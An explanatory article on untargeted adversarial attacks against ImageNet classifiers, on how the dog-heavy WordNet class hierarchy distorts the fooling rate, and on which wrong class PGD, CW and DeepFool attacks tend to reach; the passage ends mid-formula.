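# Where untargeted adversarial attacks on ImageNet send images, and how the class hierarchy changes the measure of their success

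## ImageNet's classes and how an untargeted attack is counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the picture a wrong label. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do. Much of the research on such attacks uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually score an untargeted attack by counting the pictures whose label changes. More than a hundred of the classes are breeds of dog, so changing a picture's label from one breed to another adds as much to the score as changing it from a breed of dog to a truck.

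### The 1,000 classes

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University first released in 1985. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into "synsets", one for each concept, so a word with two meanings appears in two synsets. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", whose synsets for the bird and the machine are both ImageNet classes. WordNet also arranges its nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Chair is under furniture, and each breed of dog is under dog, which is under canine, and so on up to organism.

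In August 2014 the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). People test attacks on a much smaller subset, which was used in the yearly competition that the paper describes and is what most researchers now mean by "ImageNet". It has 1,000 synsets, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. The competition's organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers commonly test on the validation images instead, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does.

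The organisers picked the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another. There is therefore no class for "dog", and a classifier shown a dog has to name a breed because it can't fall back on a more general label. In the first year the organisers drew the synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012, as Russakovsky and colleagues report, they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the total to 120 breeds. The list has stayed the same since.

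Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted the classes under each branch of the hierarchy. Organism has 410 and Artifact has 522, which leaves 68 for everything else (fruit, vegetables, fungi, drinks, geological formations and a few more). The table gives some of their counts. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives the chance that a wrong label drawn at random from the other 999 classes would fall in the same branch as the right one.

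| Branch | Classes | Chance that a random wrong label stays in the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 40.9% |
| Mammalian | 218 | 21.7% |
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% |
| Primate | 20 | 1.9% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% |
| Reptilian | 36 | 3.5% |
| Artifact | 522 | 52.2% |
| Instrumentation | 353 | 35.2% |
| Clothing | 49 | 4.8% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 2.1% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 0.3% |

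The classes are spread very unevenly across the tree. Canines, which include a few wild relatives of the dog such as the timber wolf and the red fox, make up 60% of the mammal classes. There are ten times as many canine classes as feline classes, and more than twice as many as bird classes. Three classes are of people, which the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists as groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

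The basenji, a breed of hunting dog, is one of the 1,000 classes, and 129 of the other classes are also canines. The tiger shares its group with only 12 other feline classes. An attack that chose wrong labels at random would therefore give a basenji image another canine label about eleven times as often as it gave a tiger image another feline label.

Some of the lopsidedness comes from WordNet itself. *BREEDS* (2020), which regroups ImageNet's classes to build new tests for classifiers, reports that the subtree under "dog" is 25 times the size of the subtree under "cat" (a narrower group than Feline, which includes wild species such as the tiger and the cheetah). It also warns that WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings, so its intermediate nodes do not always suit object recognition. For example, in the tree that Ozbulak and colleagues use, wheeled vehicles are classed as containers, alongside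 vessels.

Ordinary training does not use the class hierarchy. The standard training loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the right class, so how the 1,000 classes are grouped does not affect it. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that the type of classifier that dominated the field at the time was trained without any use of the hierarchy.

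### What makes an image adversarial

For each image, a classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest logit. The K classes with the highest logits are its top-K classes for that image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the definitions that most later work follows. Given a source image x whose correct class is known, an adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to x and that the classifier gets wrong.

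Researchers measure how close two images are in several ways. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the images, with all the pixel values taken as coordinates. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With L∞ it is natural to fix a budget in advance, written ε (epsilon), so that the attack may alter every pixel value by at most ε. Ozbulak and colleagues set ε to 38/255 for one of their two attacks, so a pixel value could move by up to 38 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 15% of the range. They chose this large budget because they wanted many adversarial images that would also fool other models. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, allowed 10 steps, or about 4%. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so raising ε can only add to the classes that an attack is able to reach.

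In a targeted attack, the attacker names a wrong class, and only that class counts as success. If the attacker wants the basenji classified as a tow truck and the model classifies it as an Ibizan hound, the attack has failed, though the same image would count as a success for an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful and leave them out of their experiments. In a footnote, they describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the closest result. If that is right, the attacker doesn't choose the class in a perfect untargeted attack, and the image goes to whichever of the 999 wrong classes takes the smallest change to reach.

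The "best case" in their own experiments is very similar to an untargeted attack. They attack all the incorrect classes and report the one that was easiest to reach. On ImageNet, they tried 100 random classes per image to save time. In the "average case" they pick the target class at random, and in the "worst case" they report the class that was hardest to reach.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, its architecture and parameters included. Without that access an attacker can compute the perturbation on some other model, the source model, and then show the result to the target model. When the image fools the target model too, the attack has transferred. ("Target" has two unrelated uses here: a target model is the model under test, and a target class is the wrong answer that a targeted attacker wants.)

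Ozbulak and colleagues compute each adversarial image on a source model, aiming for a particular wrong class c, and then test it on a target model. They call the transfer targeted if the target model also predicts c, and untargeted if it predicts any other wrong class. In their work, "untargeted" therefore describes the result on the target model, even though every image was made to reach a specific class.

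### Three attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at the source image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one small step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

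Here L is the loss of a model with parameters θ when the correct label is y. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss, the sign function reduces that to "up" or "down", and α is the step size. Π then moves the image back into the allowed set S around x, for instance to within ε of x at every pixel. The only label in the formula is the correct one, so this form of PGD moves the image away from "basenji" without specifying a class to move it toward. The targeted version replaces y with the chosen class and the plus sign with a minus sign; Ozbulak and colleagues ran that version for 50 steps.

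The attack of Carlini and Wagner, or CW for short, has no fixed budget. It minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty f. They built it as a targeted attack, but an untargeted version needs only a different penalty, which *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) writes out as

$$f(x') = \max\left\{ Z(x')_l - \max_{i \neq l} Z(x')_i ,\; -\kappa \right\}$$

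where Z(x′) stands for the logits and l for the correct class. The penalty falls as the correct class loses its lead over its strongest rival, and it stops falling once the rival is ahead by κ. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for such attacks, finds the smallest c that works by binary search.

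DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), tries to find the smallest change to an image that alters its label. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, which makes the boundary with each other class flat and its distance easy to compute. It then moves the image to the nearest boundary, makes a new linear approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the change by 2% to push the image across the boundary. It sets no limit ε on the size of the change. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes averaged about 0.2% of the L2 size of the image, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which is PGD with a single step. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

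The three attacks differ in how directly they choose the wrong class. DeepFool compares the distances to the other classes at every step and moves the image toward the nearest. Untargeted CW pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest. In PGD, the new label is a by-product of increasing the loss on the correct label.

### The fooling rate

To turn single attacks into a score, researchers mostly use the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Mopuri and colleagues write it as

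$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{pre-attack label}(i) \neq \text{post-attack label}(i)\right)$$

where N is the number of images and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree.

The fooling rate compares the new label with the model's original prediction, whereas Carlini and Wagner define an adversarial example by the correct label. The two measures differ on images that the model already misclassifies. Under Carlini and Wagner's definition, such an image counts as a success without any change, and they point out that with an 80% accurate classifier, 20% of a best-case attack's successes come this way. Under the fooling rate, the attacker still has to change the label, and could even succeed by restoring the correct one. Most studies avoid this problem by using only images that the model initially classifies correctly. Mopuri and colleagues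 used 10,000 such images from the validation set.

Suppose the model correctly labels all 50 basenji images in the validation set. One attack makes it label 45 of them as other dog breeds, mostly Ibizan hound, while a second makes it label 45 of them as tow trucks. Both attacks have a fooling rate of 45/50, or 90%, because each relabelled image adds 1 to the sum, however far its new label is from basenji in the class hierarchy.

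The formula depends only on whether the new label differs from the old one. A change from "basenji" to "Ibizan hound" counts the same as a change to "tow truck", wherever the new labels sit in WordNet and even if the model ranked Ibizan hound second before the attack and tow truck six-hundredth. The formula also doesn't measure how far the old label has fallen, so "basenji" could still be in second place with a score just below the new label's.

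Mopuri and colleagues show the same thing with a real image of a mixing bowl, which they used to test seven attacks on GoogLeNet. DeepFool changed the label to eggnog, a reasonable guess because pictures of eggnog nearly always contain something like a bowl. The other attacks produced labels including thimble, wool and viaduct, and each of these counts as one success, just as eggnog does.

Canine classes account for 6,500 of the 50,000 validation images, so an attack that could only move images from one canine class to another would still have a fooling rate of 13%. An attack limited to felines in the same way would get 1.3%. The tenfold gap would come entirely from which synsets the competition's organisers chose in 2012 and before.

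There is still a respectable case for counting this way. Mopuri and colleagues, who want better measures, grant that all label changes are equal from the standpoint of robustness, because a robust system should not permit any. They object because in some settings it is tolerable to confuse two breeds but not to misread a stop sign.

The competition's organisers applied the same idea to ordinary errors. For a time they also computed a hierarchical error, because they considered it less harmful to confuse two breeds of dog than to confuse a dog with a container ship. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that they dropped it after 2011 because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simpler measures did. But those entries were classifiers tested on unaltered photographs, and the measures might not agree when used to rank attacks. The two imaginary attacks on the basenjis have the same fooling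 rate but would score very differently on any measure that took account of the hierarchy.

Whether real attacks differ in that way depends on which classes attacked images reach and whether those classes should affect the score.

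## Measuring how far apart two classes are

A score that treats "Ibizan hound" differently from "tow truck" needs a rule for how far each is from "basenji". *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (Wu, Tygert and LeCun, 2017) treats it as known in advance that a sheepdog is closer to a poodle than to a skyscraper. Most pairs of classes are less clear-cut, and Ozbulak and colleagues concede that the right way to measure similarity may depend on context.

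Four rules for measuring how far apart two classes are recur in work on ImageNet. One uses fixed groups of classes, two use positions in the WordNet tree, and one uses the weights of a trained classifier.

### Superclasses

The simplest rule sorts the classes into groups, or superclasses, and treats a wrong label as close if it shares a group with the right one:

$$s(a,b)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ share a superclass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

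Ozbulak and colleagues take their groups from nested nodes of the WordNet tree, such as Canine, Mammalian and Organism. If an attack makes the model label the basenji a tiger, the new label is outside Canine but inside Mammalian, so whether the mistake counts as distant or close depends on which group is used. Larger groups also contain more of the possible wrong labels, so more mistakes count as close whatever the attack does.

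A superclass also separates classes only into those inside it and those outside it. If the superclass is Canine, a timber wolf counts as being as close to a basenji as any other dog breed is, and a tiger counts as being as far from a basenji as a tow truck is.

### Height of the lowest common ancestor

The paths that lead up the tree from two classes first meet at a node called their lowest common ancestor. Its height is the number of levels from that node down to the lowest class beneath it, and a greater height means that mistaking one class for the other is worse. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses this height as its basic measure of severity. Bertinetto and colleagues credit the measure to the early ImageNet papers, among them *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010).

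Deng and colleagues gave each pair of classes its own cost. For class k, the average cost is

$$L_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{f(x_i),\,k}$$

where m is the number of test images of class k, f(x_i) is the predicted class for the i-th of them, and C holds the cost of each possible confusion. If every wrong label costs 1, this is the ordinary error rate. If the cost is the height of the common ancestor, distant mistakes count for more.

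The number of classes under a node grows roughly exponentially with the node's height, so a small difference between two average heights can correspond to a large difference in the number of classes covered. In a tree that splits in two at every node, an ancestor at height 3 covers 8 classes and one at height 10 covers 1,024. The ImageNet tree that Bertinetto and colleagues use has a height of 13 and covers 608 classes. If the growth were even, each step up would cover about 1.6 times as many classes.

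The average also depends on which images it includes. On that tree, an ordinarily trained network got 31.58% of the test images wrong, and the average height of its mistakes was 6.97. If each correct answer counts as zero, the average over all images is 2.20. Barz and Denzler's method, which trains the network to take the tree into account, made milder mistakes (6.69 on average) but more of them (41.53%), so its average over all images was worse, at 2.78.

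Bertinetto and colleagues found that the average over all images follows the plain error rate almost exactly, which fits the competition organisers' decision to drop their hierarchical error after 2011. This is because severity barely varies among these networks, from 6.58 to 6.98. Attacks may differ much more in severity, but an average over all images would still mix up how many labels an attack changes with how far it moves them. Averaging over only the fooled images would avoid this.

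Another option is to report both the number of mistakes and the sum of their heights, as *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) does. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ordinary training led to 2,227 mistakes with a sum of about 5,243, or about 2.4 per mistake. A classifier in the style of YOLO-v2, which works its way down the class tree, made 44% more mistakes. The sum rose by 127%, so its mistakes were also worse on average, at about 3.7 each.

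### Wu-Palmer similarity

Wu-Palmer similarity comes from computational linguistics, where Wu and Palmer (1994) introduced it in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*. It also uses the lowest common ancestor, but it counts levels from the top of the tree instead of the bottom:

$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b)=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

Here c is the lowest common ancestor of a and b, and the root of the tree has depth 1. Two identical classes score 1.

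The depths in this example are illustrative, not WordNet's. Suppose "dog" is at depth 10, the basenji is directly below it at depth 11, and the Ibizan hound is at depth 13, because "hunting dog" and "hound" come in between. The two breeds' deepest common ancestor is "dog", so they score 2 × 10 / (11 + 13) = 20/24, or 0.83. Now suppose the tow truck is also at depth 13, and its deepest common ancestor with the basenji is a very general node for physical objects, at depth 4. Their score is 2 × 4 / (11 + 13) = 8/24, or 0.33. The denominators are the same, so the scores differ only because the common ancestors are at different depths.

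The truck's score is well above zero because even unrelated objects share a few general ancestors. Mopuri and colleagues scored all pairs of the 1,000 classes and found that half the pairs score above 0.4 and about 95% score below 0.7. A score of 0.4 or 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two classes are related. The researchers count a label change as a real confusion only if the old and new labels score below 0.7, though they suggest other thresholds for other uses.

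With that threshold, about 5% of the 499,500 possible pairs count as close, or roughly 25,000. The 130 canine classes form 8,385 pairs among themselves. Mopuri and colleagues report high scores throughout the block of dog breeds. If all the canine pairs do pass 0.7, then pairs within just 13% of the classes make up about a third of the close pairs in ImageNet.

Wu-Palmer similarity and ancestor height can rank pairs of classes differently, even though both are computed from the same ancestor. Take two kinds of fungus directly below a node at depth 4 that has no deeper descendants. Their ancestor has a height of 1, and their Wu-Palmer similarity is 8/10, or 0.80. The basenji and the Ibizan hound have an ancestor with a height of at least 3, but their similarity is 0.83. The fungi are therefore closer than the dogs by height but less similar by Wu-Palmer. Both measures depend on how finely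 WordNet divides each part of the tree, but in different ways.

The choice between WordNet measures may not matter much in practice. Bertinetto and colleagues also tried the Jiang-Conrath distance, which accounts for how much information each concept carries, and saw no meaningful difference from ancestor height.

### Visual similarity

WordNet has no information about what things look like. Mopuri and colleagues know of no equivalent tree based on appearance, and they consider it very difficult to collect human judgements for so many classes. They therefore take visual similarity from the classifier itself.

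The final layer of a classifier has one vector of weights for each class. To compute the logit for a class, the network multiplies that vector by the features that its earlier layers have extracted from the image. The better the features line up with the weights, the higher the logit, so Mopuri and colleagues treat the weight vector as the network's template for the class. The visual similarity of classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

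$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j)=\frac{W_i^{\top}W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

These values are much lower than Wu-Palmer scores. In GoogLeNet, the lowest is about −0.25 and 95% are below 0.1, so Mopuri and colleagues use 0.1 as the threshold. Like the 0.7 threshold for Wu-Palmer, it treats roughly the top 5% of pairs as close.

The two measures can diverge widely, as they do for brain coral and jackfruit. One is an animal and the other a fruit, and their Wu-Palmer score is 0.46, only a little above the middle of the range for ImageNet pairs. But both have a bumpy, rounded surface, and the cosine between their weights in GoogLeNet is 0.23, more than twice the threshold. When DeepFool moved an image from one class to the other, the new label had already ranked second before the attack. Confusing the two is therefore a serious error by WordNet but an understandable one given the network's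 weights. Mopuri and colleagues add that such cases are not very common, and that the labels a network ranks highly are generally similar by both measures.

The cosine also reflects the surroundings in which objects are photographed. Eggnog and mixing bowl score 0.25, higher than coral and jackfruit, because the drink and the bowl appear in the same photographs. Yurt and alp score 0.137, which Mopuri and colleagues attribute partly to their similar outlines and partly to the sky and landscape around them. An attack that exploits a network's reliance on background would therefore look mild by this measure.

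The measure is also somewhat circular. If a badly trained network had nearly the same template for dogs and trucks, an attack that turned dogs into trucks would count as a small confusion because the network was so bad at telling them apart. Mopuri and colleagues defend the measure by comparing four networks, whose similarities for the same pair of classes had an average variance of 0.0006. That corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.02, which is small next to a threshold of 0.1. But all four are convolutional networks trained on the same photographs, so they could easily misjudge the same classes in the same way.

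### The objection to WordNet

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) make the sharpest criticism of the WordNet measures in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. They call WordNet "fundamentally unsuitable" for grouping classes well, because classes that look alike or are closely related are often far apart in the tree, while very different ones are close together. They state this as a belief and don't count how many pairs are misplaced, but examples are easy to find. Coral and jackfruit are far apart, and wheeled vehicles are next to vessels.

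Peychev and colleagues went through all 1,000 classes by hand and put together those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. They ended up with 161 superclasses of between 2 and 31 classes each, with a median of 4. Many of these cut across WordNet:

- Three sharks share a group with two whales, the dugong and the sea lion.
- Three snakes share a group with two lizards, because all five are green.
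- The artichoke and the cardoon are grouped with the pineapple.
- Coral fungus is in the same group as brain coral and the sea anemone.

They also wanted to avoid groups that were too general, so they split the dogs into 15 groups, which can overlap. The basenji is in one with beagles, pointers and spaniels and in another with the slender hounds, so it is close to both the beagle and the whippet, which are not close to each other. It shares a group with 35 other classes, compared with 129 under WordNet's Canine. The Ibizan hound is among the 35, but the pug and the Siberian husky are not, so an attack that turned basenjis into pugs would stay within the superclass under WordNet but not under these groups.

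The hand-made groups don't match the network's weights either. They separate brain coral from jackfruit, eggnog from mixing bowl, and yurt from alp, though each pair passes the cosine threshold. 74 classes, including banana, umbrella and traffic light, belong to no group, so any wrong label for one of them counts as distant.

The groups were designed to sort the ordinary mistakes of 962 ImageNet classifiers, with no attack involved. The sorting program tries explanations in order, from the mildest to the most serious, and stops at the first that fits. It first removes answers that are actually correct, such as "tusker", a separate class, for a picture labelled "African elephant", or "barn" for a picture of an ox and a barn. It then checks whether the wrong label shares a group, or superclass, with a correct one. If it does, the mistake is "fine-grained" and counts as minor.

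The program then checks whether the picture shows something that has no class of its own. For example, one picture labelled "coral reef" shows two butterflyfish, and the classifier's answer, "rock beauty", is the closest fish on the list. To find these cases, the program uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. Some of the candidate names come from neighbouring nodes in WordNet, which the method does not use to draw up the groups. In the last two checks, the program looks for atypical specimens and for things that often appear together, such as ski masks and skis. It classifies any remaining mistake as a severe failure.

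Fine-grained mistakes made up as much as 88% of the real errors on organisms and 50% of those on artifacts. For the best classifiers, the program could explain up to 85% of all real errors. Severe failures also made up a smaller share of errors as accuracy rose.

Bertinetto and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using WordNet. They compared well-known ImageNet networks and found that the number of mistakes had dropped sharply over the years, but the distribution of their severity, measured by ancestor height, had hardly changed. The choice of groups can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies used different networks and Bertinetto and colleagues counted every departure from the official label as a mistake, including answers such as "barn". Still, the disagreement shows that whether a field appears to be making progress can depend on how severity is measured.

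Some evidence suggests that the hand-made groups match expert opinion. In 2022 Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of experts sort the mistakes of one large classifier, and the panel judged 242 of them to be fine-grained. The program also labelled 192 of those (79%) as fine-grained, along with 32 mistakes that the panel had explained in some other way. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of superclasses reflects their personal biases.

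### The case for keeping it

The main defense of WordNet is that nobody can adjust it to suit a result. It is public and predates ImageNet, and its compilers were interested in the meanings of words. As Mopuri and colleagues note, WordNet similarities do not depend on the network under test, so laboratories that attack different networks can use the same scale. Ozbulak and colleagues have published a class hierarchy file for this purpose.

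Although WordNet is organized by word meaning, it also reflects which classes classifiers have trouble telling apart. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on 7,404 classes and charted which ones they confused, with the classes in WordNet order. Most of the confusion fell into blocks along the diagonal, which means that the classifiers mainly mixed up classes from the same part of the tree. The two largest blocks roughly matched animals and artifacts, and smaller blocks appeared within them. For a picture of a German shepherd, "husky" was harder to rule out than "dishrag". These classifiers predate modern networks and were rarely right, but the chart covers far more classes than the usual 1,000.

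Bertinetto and colleagues tested this differently, by shuffling the nodes of a tree and training networks to respect the shuffled version. The networks were far worse at keeping their mistakes close in the shuffled tree than in the real one. This happened with both WordNet and a biological taxonomy of species, which suggests that the real trees reflect some structure in the images that an arbitrary tree does not.

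Neither result shows that WordNet is reliable for every pair of classes. Deng and colleagues describe the block pattern as "by no means exact", with fainter stripes of confusion between distant parts of the tree, and Peychev and colleagues' complaint applies to those stripes. WordNet seems dependable for telling a dog from a truck, but much less so for deciding whether a particular animal resembles a particular fruit. It is therefore safer to use for an average over thousands of images than for judging a single image.

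Neutrality is also a weaker reason to prefer WordNet to the hand-made groups than to prefer it to the cosine. Peychev and colleagues have published their groups as code, so anyone testing a new attack can now use a list that was fixed beforehand and does not depend on the network. WordNet's remaining advantages over that list are that it covers all 1,000 classes and gives degrees of distance instead of a yes or no.

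Similarity can also be learned from text, without a hand-built tree like WordNet. DeViSE, one of the methods that Bertinetto and colleagues tested, represents each class name as a vector learned from Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts have nearby vectors. It works only for names that occur in the text, so Bertinetto and colleagues could not run it on their species dataset.

Using WordNet still leaves some decisions to the researcher. Some of its nodes have more than one parent, so it is not strictly a tree, and Bertinetto and colleagues had to alter it slightly to make it one. The researcher also has to choose the threshold for Wu-Palmer or the node that defines a superclass. They could make an attack look harmless by choosing Organism as the superclass, or dangerous by choosing a single family of terriers.

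## Theory: which class an untargeted attack reaches first

The class that an untargeted attack reaches depends on how far the image is from the boundary between its class and every other class, and on the route the attack takes. Both are easiest to work out for a linear classifier, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

### The distance to each boundary

A linear classifier gives class k the score

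$$z_k = w_k^{\top}x + b_k$$

where x is the image as a list of pixel values, w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. Suppose the correct class y has the highest score. The boundary with class k consists of the images for which z_y and z_k are equal. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the gap between the two scores shrinks by (w_k − w_y)·δ. For a given L2 size, the gap shrinks fastest when δ points in the same direction as w_k − w_y, and each unit of change then removes ‖w_y − w_k‖ from it. The distance to the boundary is therefore

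$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert_2}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive this formula for DeepFool, which moves the image toward the class with the smallest d_k. When the image reaches that class's boundary, no third class can have a higher score, because the image would have had to cross the third class's boundary first.

For an L∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weight differences instead, and this can change which class is nearest. Suppose two wrong classes, A and B, both score 6 below the correct class. A's weights differ from the correct class's at one pixel, by 3. B's differ at four pixels, by 1 each. In L2, the boundary with A is 6/3 = 2 away and the boundary with B is 6/2 = 3 away. L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so changing four pixels by the same amount counts no more than changing one. A is still 2 away, but B is only 6/4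 = 1.5 away.

### Why similarity works in both directions

A class that resembles the correct one usually scores nearly as high, so the numerator is small, which brings the boundary closer. But the two classes also have similar weights, so a change that raises one score tends to raise the other almost as much. The denominator is therefore small too, which pushes the boundary away.

Either effect can win. Suppose the scores for a picture of a basenji are 12 for basenji, 10 for Ibizan hound and 8 for tow truck. The basenji's weights differ from the hound's by 1 and from the truck's by 4. The distances are then

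$$d_{\text{hound}} = \frac{12-10}{1} = 2.0 \qquad d_{\text{truck}} = \frac{12-8}{4} = 1.0$$

The hound is the runner-up, but the truck is half as far away. The hound would be nearer if its weight difference were more than half as large as the truck's.

If the constants b_k are all zero, the score gap is (w_y − w_k)·x. Halving the weight difference without changing its direction then also halves the gap, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. The distance depends instead on how strongly the photograph shows the features that distinguish the two classes. A basenji with unusually large ears might be very close to the boundary with the Ibizan hound, while a more typical basenji is far from it.

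The last layer of a deep network is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are features instead of pixels. The cosines that Mopuri and colleagues computed between GoogLeNet's class weight vectors therefore give a rough idea of how much the denominator varies in that layer. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the length of the difference between two of them is proportional to √(2(1 − cosine)). About 95% of the cosines are between −0.25 and 0.1, and across that range the length of the difference varies by only 18%. For the truck's weight difference to be four times as long as the hound's, the cosine between the two dog classes would have to be at least 0.92, compared with 0.25 for eggnog and mixing bowl.

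So in feature space, the score gap probably decides which class is nearest for most images, and that class is usually the runner-up. This fits Mopuri and colleagues' observation that DeepFool mostly just swaps the top two labels. But the calculation ignores the earlier layers, and small pixel changes may alter some features much more easily than others.

### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

PGD does not compute any distances, and the loss whose gradient it follows is usually cross-entropy, the standard training loss. The network first turns its scores into probabilities:

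$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, or −z_y + log Σ e^{z_j}. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient with respect to the image as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p_y is the sum of the probabilities of the wrong classes. Substituting that sum gives

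$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each bracket is the direction that closes the gap with class k fastest, which in a linear classifier is w_k − w_y. A cross-entropy attack therefore moves the image along a weighted sum of the directions toward all the wrong classes, where each weight is the probability of that class. With an L∞ budget, PGD keeps only the sign of this sum at each pixel.

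Suppose a model shown a picture of a basenji assigns a probability of 0.60 to basenji, 0.30 to Ibizan hound, 0.05 to tow truck, and 0.05 spread evenly over the other 997 classes. The wrong classes total 0.40, so the hound gets 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the weight, the truck gets 12.5%, and each of the other 997 gets about 0.01%. The blend also depends on the lengths of the brackets. If the truck's bracket is four times as long as the hound's, as in the earlier example, the truck's pull is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, compared with 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for the hound.

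The weights also depend on the scale of the scores, even though multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither the labels nor the distances. Halving all the scores in this example would cut the hound's share of the weight from 75% to 7%, because the 997 low-ranked classes would together hold most of it. Doubling them would raise the hound's share to 97%. Cross-entropy attacks therefore concentrate on the runner-up much more when the model is confident.

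When the network is so confident that p_y is almost 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One network was 81.30% accurate on unaltered images and 79.67% accurate under a cross-entropy attack, but an attack that used a different loss lowered its accuracy to 41.16%.

The margin loss is the CW attack's penalty with the sign reversed and without the cutoff at κ. Its gradient is ∇z_m − ∇z_y, where m is the wrong class that currently has the highest score, so the other wrong classes don't contribute to it. In the four-probability example, the hound would get 100% of the weight instead of 75%.

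The choice of attack can determine which class an image reaches first, even with only three classes and the same scores as before, 12, 10 and 8. This example assumes that the directions toward the hound and the truck are at right angles, and that the gradient attacks start at the source image and take tiny steps in L2.

| Attack | Class reached | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Tow truck | 1.0 |
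| PGD with cross-entropy | Tow truck | about 1.17 |
| PGD with margin loss | Ibizan hound | 2.0 |

The margin attack moves toward the hound because the hound has the higher score, and the truck's score never overtakes it on the way. The cross-entropy attack also starts out mostly toward the hound, but even a small movement toward the truck quickly raises the truck's score, which increases its weight, and the attack soon turns toward the truck. With a budget of 1.5, the margin attack would fail and the other two would succeed.

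*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the margin loss and cross-entropy often perform about equally well on real networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss more reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Alternating between the two losses within a single run lowered the networks' accuracy by about one more percentage point.

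### When the attack stops

DeepFool stops once the label changes, so its final class is the first one it reaches. PGD often continues after that. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, returns the image with the highest loss from the whole run. Gowal and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop at the first success. Two programs could therefore take an image along the same path and report different classes.

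An untargeted attack can move an image well past the point where it is first misclassified. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, measured the margin loss along the straight line from each source image to its final adversarial image, on a network trained to resist attacks. For cross-entropy attacks, the average loss passed the point of misclassification 42% of the way along the line, so the predicted class could still change over the remaining 58%.

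A larger budget can also change the final class. In a linear classifier with an L2 budget of ε, the largest lead that class k can gain over the correct class is

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w_k - w_y\rVert_2 - (z_y - z_k)$$

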